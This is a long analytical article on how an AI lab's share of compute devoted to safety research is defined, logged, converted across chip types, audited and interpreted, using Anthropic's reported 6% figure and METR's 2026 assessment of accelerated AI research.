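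If a lab later trains on a customer's conversation, the compute used to serve that conversation has also produced training data. Larsen and Dean put such compute in a category called "trained on", which also covers conversations that the lab paraphrases before training on them. This category accounts for 2% of their imaginary lab's compute, and they add it to the 64% for capabilities research to get 66%. The safety share barely changes, because only a small part of the lab's large serving compute feeds training in this example. Timing is a more awkward problem, because a lab may not know in July which of that month's conversations it will want to train on in October.

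Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of compute in a session, 0.8 on a safety evaluation and 0.2 on repairing the code for a training run. If the lab classifies whole sessions by Larsen and Dean's rule, the full unit counts as capabilities. If it classifies each session by its main purpose, the full unit counts as safety. If it classifies jobs separately, 0.8 counts as safety. The difference is small here, but it would grow as agents took over more research. Splitting sessions by job is the most accurate method, and it requires records that connect each agent to the jobs it starts.

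### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

People who favour a broad definition can argue that much of the most important safety work happens while a lab is building its products. A lab that uses 8 units of compute to make its next model honest and obedient has probably done more for its users than one that uses 1 unit to publish a paper about honesty. Under a narrow definition, only the paper counts as safety. The published figure could then mislead the public about the lab's safety effort and encourage the lab to keep its safety researchers apart from the people who train the models.

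But customers also want honest and obedient models, so a lab would do much of this training even if it cared nothing about safety. A broadly defined safety share can therefore be high at a lab that makes no sacrifice for safety. It is also easy to inflate, because nearly every improvement to a model has some connection to reliability. A company under pressure to report a higher number could use that connection to count more of its existing research as safety.

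A narrow definition is harder to manipulate in this way. It also comes closer to measuring how much compute a lab uses without speeding the arrival of more powerful systems, which is what supporters of pacing want to know.

But a narrow definition also gives a lab a reason not to look for capabilities benefits in its safety work, because reporting one lowers the lab's share. Westover and Sheffield's approach partly addresses this by counting doubtful work as capabilities from the start. The lab then has to show that a project is narrow before it can claim the exemption, so it gains less by staying silent.

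If a lab publishes only one number, the narrow definition is better, because overstating safety compute would do more harm than understating it. Reporting mixed work separately would be better still. The imaginary lab could report 9% for safety (including its dangerous-capability evaluations), 21% for mixed or disputed work, and 70% for capabilities. Readers who prefer a broad definition of safety could add the first two figures, while others could use the first alone. The lab would have to draw two boundaries instead of one, but a mistake at either would do less damage because nobody would have to count disputed work entirely as safety or entirely as capabilities.

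A lab will probably want to change whichever definition it chooses as agents take on new kinds of work. When it does, it should publish at least one period's figures under both the old and new rules. Otherwise, a rise from 6% to 9% could mean that the lab had increased its safety research by half, or only that it had started to count its evaluations as safety.

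## Producing the figures and having them checked

Once a lab has settled its definitions, it still has to apply them to every job on its chips and convince outsiders that it did so honestly. Larsen and Dean propose that the company log its workloads, classify and total them, and publish the result, which an independent auditor would then verify. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail. The proposal is still specific enough to show which choices a lab has to make and how much each one can change the published figure.

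### Logging the workloads

The company begins with a database that accounts for all its compute in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI work, though Larsen and Dean also use the word for Google's and Amazon's AI chips. Every entry gives the number of hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the workload. (Tokens, in the table below, are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

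| Workload | Who ran it | What the entry describes | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens and, where the lab may keep it, the transcript | Whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The internal user's key | Model, tokens and, where the lab may keep it, the transcript | Research jobs launched, and whether the output feeds into training |
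| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, tokens and, where the lab may keep it, the transcript | The workloads it watches |

The links are probably the most useful part of the log. They let a lab total the compute for its AI-driven research with and without the experiments that agents started, and publish both numbers. They also let it report the compute used for monitoring next to the compute used by the agents being monitored, and divide a session's compute between the agent's safety work and capabilities work.

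Keeping a log of individual jobs seems worth the extra work for a figure that a lab plans to publish repeatedly. Totalling compute by team would be much easier, since the lab presumably has to divide its chips among teams anyway, and the totals wouldn't contain customers' conversations or researchers' code. But if the lab changed a definition, it couldn't recalculate old figures from team totals alone. With a job log, it could apply the new definition to last year's entries and publish both versions.

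Some customers have zero data retention agreements, which forbid the lab to keep their conversations. For these customers, Larsen and Dean would have the lab log the token count but not the transcript. An auditor could then establish how much compute a customer used, but would know much less about what it was used for.

The lab also has to decide which chips belong in the database. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. There is good reason to count that compute, since Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. But a developer may not have operational control over those chips and so can't move them to research, and a measure of how a lab allocates its compute arguably shouldn't include compute it can't allocate. OpenAI, by contrast, booked only 20% of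 the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models before 2026 and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total.

If two labs followed these different conventions, their shares of total compute would not be comparable. Suppose a lab uses 68 of its 100 units of compute for research and 10 of the rest to serve customers through cloud partners. Research is 68% of the total if those 10 units are counted and about 76% if they are not. The safety share is the same in both cases because its denominator is research compute only.

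### Converting chips to a common unit

Anthropic rents Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Adding up chip-hours without converting them would treat all these chips as equally fast.

Epoch AI converts them by using each manufacturer's stated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation that AI models can use. An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations a second, so

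H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (the chip's speed ÷ 1,979)

By this measure, an Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s. A Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations a second, counts as 0.656 of an H100 (1,299 ÷ 1,979).

Suppose a lab with these three kinds of chip logs the following hours in one week. The amounts are invented and in thousands.

| Use | H100 | GB200 | Trainium2 | All chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
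|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 100 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 1,243 |
| Safety research | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 100 | 300 | 440 | 490 |
| Misuse filters | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Idle | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 127 |
| Total | 200 | 550 | 550 | 1,300 | 1,953 |

Capabilities research converts to 100 + (400 × 2.53) + (200 × 0.656) = 1,243. Safety research accounts for 60 of the 760 thousand research hours (7.9%) before conversion and 60 of 1,303 (4.6%) after it.

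The share falls because this lab's safety researchers work only on H100s, while the capabilities teams have most of the faster GB200s. If the safety researchers had used 60,000 hours on GB200s instead, their share would be 10.9% after conversion and still 7.9% before it. A lab that gives its safety team older chips will therefore look better if it reports unconverted chip-hours. If every team used the same mixture of chips, the conversion would not affect the shares.

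A lab could also convert between chips by electrical power instead of speed. Epoch AI estimates this power, including a share of the surrounding equipment, at 1,453 watts for an H100, 2,090 for a GB200 and 871 for a Trainium2. The lab would then count a GB200 as 1.44 H100s and a Trainium2 as 0.60, and the safety share in the example would be 7.0%. This would make the figures easier to compare with electricity bills. But newer chips do more work for each watt, so a conversion by power understates the computing that goes to whichever team has the newest chips.

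Real jobs run well below the manufacturers' stated speeds, and by different amounts. For example, a chip running a model for customers often has to wait for data from its memory. The lab could get more accurate figures by measuring how fast its own jobs run on each chip, but outsiders would find it hard to repeat the measurements. The manufacturers' numbers seem better for a published figure because anyone can look them up.

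Agreement among labs on a conversion ratio matters more than finding the ideal one. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes in rules that depend on it. They want standards that are harder to game, that companies and jurisdictions can apply consistently, and that do not discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk. If each lab set its own ratio, it could pick the one that made its share look best. Larsen and Dean's report would at least make the choice visible, because it includes the conversion ratios. A lab could also publish its hours for each type of chip so that readers could do the conversion themselves, though this would show competitors what hardware it has.

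### Classifying the workloads and estimating idle time

Larsen and Dean propose that AI systems and people share the work of deciding which jobs count as capabilities. An AI classifier can read the code or transcript of every job in the log, which no human team could do. People are more useful for judging the largest jobs and the doubtful ones, and for measuring how often the classifier is wrong.

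This division works well for the capabilities total, because a few large training runs may account for most of it and people can examine those one by one. It works less well for safety research, because that tends to consist of smaller jobs. Suppose people classify a lab's largest jobs, which use 80 of its 100 units of research compute and include no safety research. A classifier handles the remaining 20 units, of which 6 are safety research. If it mislabels 5% of the safety compute and 5% of the rest, it misses 0.3 units of safety research and wrongly adds 0.7 units of other work, so the lab reports that 6.4% of its research compute went to safety instead of 6%. The errors amount to only 1% of research compute, but they all fall among the smaller jobs, which include all the safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities, which would reduce the amount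 of other work counted as safety but probably increase the amount of safety research missed.

Larsen and Dean also have a category for idle compute, which is compute that is switched off or not in use. It includes hot spares (working chips that stand ready to replace faulty ones), downtime, and new racks that have not started work. The easy way to estimate idle time is to multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and subtract the chip-hours in the log, but this counts any job missing from the log as idle time. Measuring idle time separately, from the chips' activity or power use, takes more effort but lets the lab find gaps in its records.

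This step gives the lab an account like the one Larsen and Dean invented, in which 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research, 4% goes to other research and 7% is idle. If all the other research is safety research, it takes 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, of research compute but only 4 ÷ 93, or 4.3%, of the compute in use. The 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6% only by coincidence, and the example is not evidence of how Anthropic divides the rest of its compute.

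Idle time can affect even safety's share of research compute if the lab counts it as use by the team that reserved the chips. If the capabilities teams had reserved all the idle chips in this example, research would come to 75% of compute and the safety share would be 4 ÷ 75, or 5.3%. One argument for counting idle time this way is that a team holding chips in reserve keeps everybody else from using them. But new racks that nobody has started using don't belong to any team's research, so a separate category for idle time is simpler and probably less open to dispute.

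### Choosing a reporting period and publishing

The period a report covers can matter as much as its method. Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks that covers the full two weeks, whereas Anthropic's figures cover a single week.

Imagine a lab that uses 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them on safety. For six weeks of a 13-week quarter, it also runs a large training job that takes another 100 units a week. The safety share is 6% in the seven ordinary weeks and 3% in the other six. For the whole quarter, safety research uses 78 units out of 1,900, or 4.1%. (Averaging the 13 weekly percentages would give 4.6%, which is misleading because it gives a week with little compute the same weight as a week with a lot.)

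A lab that could choose its week after seeing the results could publish either 6% or 3%, and both figures would be true. It can avoid suspicion of doing this by fixing the dates in advance, letting an outsider pick them at random, or reporting on every period without gaps. Reporting on every period is the best option, and it adds little work once the log exists.

With short reporting periods, people can see sooner whether a lab is speeding up, but competitors also learn more. A rival could infer from fortnightly figures when a lab had begun a major training run. Quarterly figures would mostly hide this, but they could also hide several weeks of unusually heavy capabilities work. A sensible compromise would be to give auditors the detailed figures every two weeks and publish a quarterly total, perhaps with a delay of a month or two.

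Besides the allocation, Larsen and Dean want each report to explain how the company made and audited the estimate. The report would also list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and give an estimated error rate. It would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

Even a sample of 30 is likely to catch large errors, though it is much weaker against small ones. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities work, the sample would miss all of it only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If 2% did, the sample would miss it about 55% of the time (0.98^30). Both calculations assume that the descriptions are honest and that a reader can recognise capabilities work from them.

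Larsen and Dean recommend that companies publish the figures through a channel that punishes misreporting. They would begin with the safety framework that large AI developers have to publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or to a specific legal requirement with real penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who were liable for the figures would have the company check itself thoroughly before any outside audit. This is persuasive, because a company's own staff can find much of the evidence more easily than an auditor can.

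Larsen and Dean acknowledge that, even with liability, executives could still deceive the public, or employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They also worry about Goodharting, in which people improve a measurement without improving the thing it is supposed to measure. This can happen without a deliberate lie, since a team has a reason to choose the description it knows will make its work look better. Larsen and Dean therefore want each company to state explicitly that it has not misclassified capabilities work or moved it to compute outside the report, a claim that is easier to hold someone to than a percentage.

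### What a checker has to establish

Lifland separates verification into two parts. Auditors must establish that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. Doing one is worth little without the other, because a log may be labelled correctly but cover only some of the company's chips, or cover all of them but be labelled falsely.

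To check the labels, an auditor needs the lab's written definitions and a random sample of jobs from the log, with their code, data and transcripts. Rerunning the lab's classifier on the sample shows whether the lab applied it as described. To test whether the classifier is right, a person or another model has to label the same jobs without seeing the lab's labels. If the lab also publishes its definitions, outsiders who disagree with a rule can work out whether it raises or lowers the share.

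Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors of compute reserved for safety check whether the lab has published all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. This would avoid most of the argument about how to label projects, because auditors would not have to judge whether each one was really about safety. A lab would have little reason to use that compute for valuable capabilities research, since its competitors could copy the work, and outsiders would easily notice a flagrant violation. However, some safety research produces material that nobody should publish, such as reliable ways to get past a model's safeguards, and if the rule had many exceptions, someone would need to judge them. The proposal is also better at enforcing a minimum than at measuring safety's share of compute, because a lab might have good commercial reasons not to publish some of its real safety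 work.

The search for other compute starts by checking that the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period equals the logged chip-hours plus the idle chip-hours. A fleet of 10,000 chips supplies 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If the log accounts for 1.55 million and separate measurements find 100,000 idle, then 30,000 are unexplained. That is 1.8% of the total, almost half the size of a safety category of 4%.

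This sum can only be as accurate as the count of chips, and outside estimates are too rough to provide that count. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% credible interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The evidence for Anthropic is mixed. The company reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of the year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations for the difference, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. Estimates this rough could reveal that a company had reported only half its compute, but not that it had left out 5%.

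An auditor with access to contracts and invoices can do far better. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so for most of the compute, the supplier has its own record of what it provided. Financial auditors often ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, and a compute auditor could similarly ask Amazon or Google to confirm a number of chips. The auditor would still have to look for suppliers the lab hadn't named. Lifland adds that labs can do research on compute that counts as serving customers, or through another company's models, so auditors have to look beyond the lab's own research systems.

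All this relies on a fair amount of cooperation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for parties who trust each other much less. Devices tap the network connections of the machines doing the work, and a secure environment examines the data and produces a report in a format both sides have agreed in advance. The inspector relies on this environment to report accurately, and the company relies on it to reveal nothing beyond the report. The design repeats computations, cross-checks the results and adds physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust any single digital component. Such a system might suit two rival governments. A lab that has invited auditors in and given them its records can start with something much simpler, and probably should, because building the more elaborate system would delay the first audited figure.

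### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the day after it published its measurements. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will do the work, which includes testing and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. The announcement doesn't list compute accounting among the tasks, although embedded evaluators are also supposed to verify in general that a company keeps its safety commitments.

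Anthropic admitted that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make a check worthless. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards, and outsiders can judge whether they followed them. Compute auditors have no comparable standards yet, so who pays them matters more.

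By mid-October, a team from METR had access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture and SecureBio as its other evaluators and mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access. Repeatability is especially relevant to compute because two auditors using the same log and definitions should arrive at nearly the same share.

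METR has not yet produced an audited compute figure, because Anthropic removed compute allocation from the scope partway through METR's assessment. Confidentiality could also limit a later audit. Anthropic lists compute information among the things it can't share publicly for commercial reasons, and it can require evaluators to redact some of their findings. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. Under similar terms, an auditor could confirm a safety share of about 6% and describe the checks without publishing how many chips Anthropic has or how it used them. That would be much better than an unaudited figure, provided the auditor could also publish the estimated error.

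Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is still voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among five principles for legislation. Several companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A legal requirement would help most if it explicitly gave evaluators access to the workload log and the compute contracts, because an evaluator who only tests models can't check either part of a compute disclosure.

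### How large an error would matter

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This assumes that auditors can put the measures in place and that the measures work against a company determined to evade them. Nobody has tried this at a frontier lab, so the 6% is an estimate based on argument rather than a measured error rate.

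The 6% error could be a percentage of all compute or of the capabilities total. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. The true figure could be 70% if the error is 6% of all compute (6 points), or about 68% if it is 6% of the capabilities total (3.8 points). Either way, a reader would still know that the lab devoted roughly two thirds of its compute to capabilities. The error would matter more under a strict limit such as the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, because 6 points would be two fifths of the allowance.

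Safety is only 4% of compute in the example, but how much the error distorts the safety share depends on what kind of error it is. Suppose the lab has another 6 units of compute that the auditors never find, and uses them all for capabilities. Research compute is then 74 units, and the safety share is 4 ÷ 74, or 5.4%, instead of 5.9%, a difference that would hardly mislead a reader. If the error is instead capabilities work that the lab has labelled as safety, even the smaller figure of 3.8 points would leave almost no safety research.

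An audit of the safety share should therefore concentrate on the jobs inside the safety category, which is small and so easy to examine closely. If auditors drew 30 projects at random in proportion to compute, inspected the code and results, and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that no more than about a tenth of the category was mislabelled. A claimed share of 5.9% would then be at least about 5.3%, before accounting for any undiscovered compute. This range is far narrower than the general estimate of 6% suggests, and the audit would need only a few skilled people.

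No limit applied to Anthropic's compute in July 2026, so it had less reason to disguise capabilities work than a company close to a cap, which is the case Larsen and Dean have in mind. Anthropic had an interest in appearing to take safety seriously, but it published a low figure and excluded mixed work that might have raised it. Errors in the figure are more likely to be ordinary ones, such as a mislabeled job or a rule that two employees applied differently.

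Some of those errors would matter less in a series of reports than in a single one. If a classifier always adds one percentage point to the safety share, a real rise from 6% to 12% appears as a rise from 7% to 13%, and the six-point increase is still correct. This holds only while the classifier and the rules stay the same, and a lab that uses its own models to classify jobs will probably want to replace them every few months. It can show the effect of each replacement by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of jobs and publishing both results.

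## What the metric shows about the pace of development

A lab can keep its safety share at 6% while it develops AI faster and faster, because the share doesn't depend on how much research compute the lab has. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 on safety and 94 on everything else. A year later it has 400 units and uses 24 on safety and 376 on everything else. The lab reports 6% both times. Under Tadepalli's formula, the lab's software would progress 1.87 times as fast (4^0.45) because of the extra compute alone.

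The share can also change a lot while the pace hardly changes. If the lab stays at 100 units and doubles its safety share to 12%, its other research falls from 94 units to 88. Even if all the other research was capabilities work, the rate of progress would only fall to (88 ÷ 94)^0.45, or 97%, of what it was. People who heard that the safety share had doubled would probably expect a bigger slowdown than 3%.

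To judge the pace, a reader needs the lab's total research compute on at least two dates, in a unit such as H100-equivalent hours. With the total and the share, the reader can work out how much compute non-safety research gained. The reader also needs to know how much research labour the lab has, including from its AI systems, and how quickly its algorithms are improving. The published accounts of Anthropic's July figures include none of these numbers, so for now the best substitutes are outside estimates and Anthropic's financial filings.

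### Anthropic's spending and its computing power

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Spending has grown roughly fourfold each year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

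TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a short report on a Chinese technology news site, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing and puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. It included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost Anthropic much more than similar compute under multi-year contracts.

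Spending is a poor measure of computing power because the short-term contracts were expensive. If short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour, the $5 billion bought only what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract, and the whole $9.9 billion bought what $7.4 billion would have. Assuming that Anthropic paid long-contract prices throughout would then overestimate its computing power by about a third. Newer chips have the opposite effect, since they usually do more computing per dollar.

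The world's chip supply gives a rough check on Anthropic's growth in computing power. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's computing power could have grown faster than this only if the company took a growing share of the world's supply. It may well have done so, but some of its fourfold growth in spending probably came from higher prices.

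Estimates of computing power itself are less precise. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) often bases its figures on electrical capacity or spending. Because the figures partly depend on the same spending data, they aren't a fully independent check on it.

OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company disclosed the total electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Two rough comparisons put Anthropic at 42% of OpenAI's cloud spending and about three quarters of its data-centre capacity. Applying these ratios to OpenAI's total gives Anthropic between 0.7 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

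If its computing power grew between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year, Anthropic had between 1.2 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the week it measured in mid-July 2026. If research took between 50% and 70% of that, the 6% for safety research was between 36,000 and 116,000 H100-equivalents. The research fractions are guesses, and the range is so wide that safety compute could triple and still fall within it. Even at the low end, though, a small percentage of Anthropic's research compute is a very large number of chips.

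The research fraction matters even more for measuring growth. If a lab's total compute quadruples in a year from 100 units to 400, but growing customer demand cuts research from 70% of the total to 40%, research compute rises from 70 units to 160, a factor of 2.3. Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly, so growth in its total compute could greatly overstate growth in its research compute. Total growth could also understate research growth if Anthropic has been moving chips from serving customers to research.

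### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most direct evidence about Anthropic's pace, and METR did not use the safety share to produce it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's explanation that the data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

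METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. The estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before it.

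The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its real acceleration smaller than it looks, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue for a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise steady pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

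METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have doubled. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on some of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than its estimate of the acceleration itself. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR about early signs that this could change soon.

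*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, includes a good objection to the 80%. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether the same advance, arriving a year later, could explain it. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

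This explanation fits the public benchmark scores about as well as METR's does. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but Anthropic redacted much of it. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted subjects as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would especially need the estimates of algorithmic progress to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

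The redactions also affected Anthropic's account of its pace. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated what was happening. Although 1.97 is less than two, most readers would not take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a figure that close.

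According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, with two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

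The second condition makes research compute directly part of a safety commitment. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments, which is also part of research compute.

### Tadepalli's argument that compute deserves more credit

Tadepalli starts from this gap. He accepts METR's estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then asks what a lab would do with its compute when its researchers became more productive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, gives the main numbers, and anyone can check most of them from his formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The argument has four steps:

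1. At first, the lab buys research compute up to the point where another chip-hour is worth only what it costs.
2. AI then makes each researcher K times as productive. Researchers have more ideas to test, and the value of another chip-hour rises by a factor of K^0.55.
3. The lab responds by adding compute, and each addition is worth a little less than the last. If the cost of a chip-hour stays constant, the lab stops when its research compute has also risen K-fold.
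4. Progress is now K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast as before.

If AI doubles researchers' productivity, for example, the extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. A logarithmic scale is the natural way to divide credit between factors that multiply, and on that scale labour always accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. AI's direct help to researchers then accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, of the acceleration, and the growth of research compute accounts for 36%. METR did not attribute the remaining 20% to AI.

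Some of METR's interviews support the idea that productive researchers want more chips. One researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another was limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by writing code.

The weakest assumption is the constant cost of compute in step 3, as Tadepalli admits. A lab gets extra research compute by buying it or by taking it from large training runs or customers, and it probably starts with the chips it can most easily spare. If each further chip-hour costs more, the lab stops adding compute sooner and AI deserves more of the credit. The table shows how his formula splits the credit when the cost of an extra chip-hour rises by different amounts each time research compute doubles.

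| Rise in the cost of an extra chip-hour per doubling of research compute | AI's share of the combined effect | Share of the whole acceleration due to AI | Share due to research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5-fold | 72% | 57% | 23% |
| 2-fold | 78% | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% | 16% |

Tadepalli thinks the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI to account for 80% of the combined effect, which he considers a steep increase. Anthropic's filing suggests that the cost is rising, since the company had to pay much more for short-term compute to meet its needs. But TMTPost does not report how much more, or whether Anthropic bought the compute for research or for customers. METR found no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next 12 months, which fits a modest rise better. On this evidence, a 1.5-fold or 2-fold rise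 per doubling seems plausible. AI's direct contribution would then be around 60% of the acceleration, about halfway between Tadepalli's figure and METR's.

Perhaps Anthropic could not move its compute fast enough. For this to raise AI's share of the combined effect to 80%, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI had made researchers four times as productive, Anthropic should have increased research compute fourfold but would have increased it only about 1.5-fold. Tadepalli finds such a small adjustment hard to believe after a full year, because allocating compute is among a frontier lab's most important decisions. Labs probably do give it that much attention, but long training runs already under way and customer contracts may keep a lab from acting on its decisions.

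The exponents could be wrong too. If labour's exponent were 0.9 and compute's 0.1, AI would account for 90% of the combined effect even at a constant cost. Tadepalli replies that a lab that divides its budget sensibly spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, so labour's exponent should be below 0.5, which would reduce AI's share further. If labour and compute depend on each other more than his formula assumes, so that extra ideas are nearly useless without chips to test them, AI's share stays under 75% even when the cost of compute rises fourfold per doubling.

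Tadepalli and METR may disagree more about how to assign credit than about the facts. AI had made research compute more useful, which gave Anthropic good reason to buy more of it, so METR could reasonably have counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect. Counting it that way is right for estimating how much slower Anthropic would be without AI help, but wrong for estimating what would happen if the company's research compute stopped growing. In the example above, freezing research compute would have held the acceleration to a factor of 1.46 instead of 2.

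Tadepalli's explanation would be wrong if Anthropic's research compute had kept growing at its old rate, and the safety share cannot show whether it did.

### Progress in algorithms

Compute figures can mislead even when the totals are known, because labs keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same chips. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of the training compute had typically been too high.

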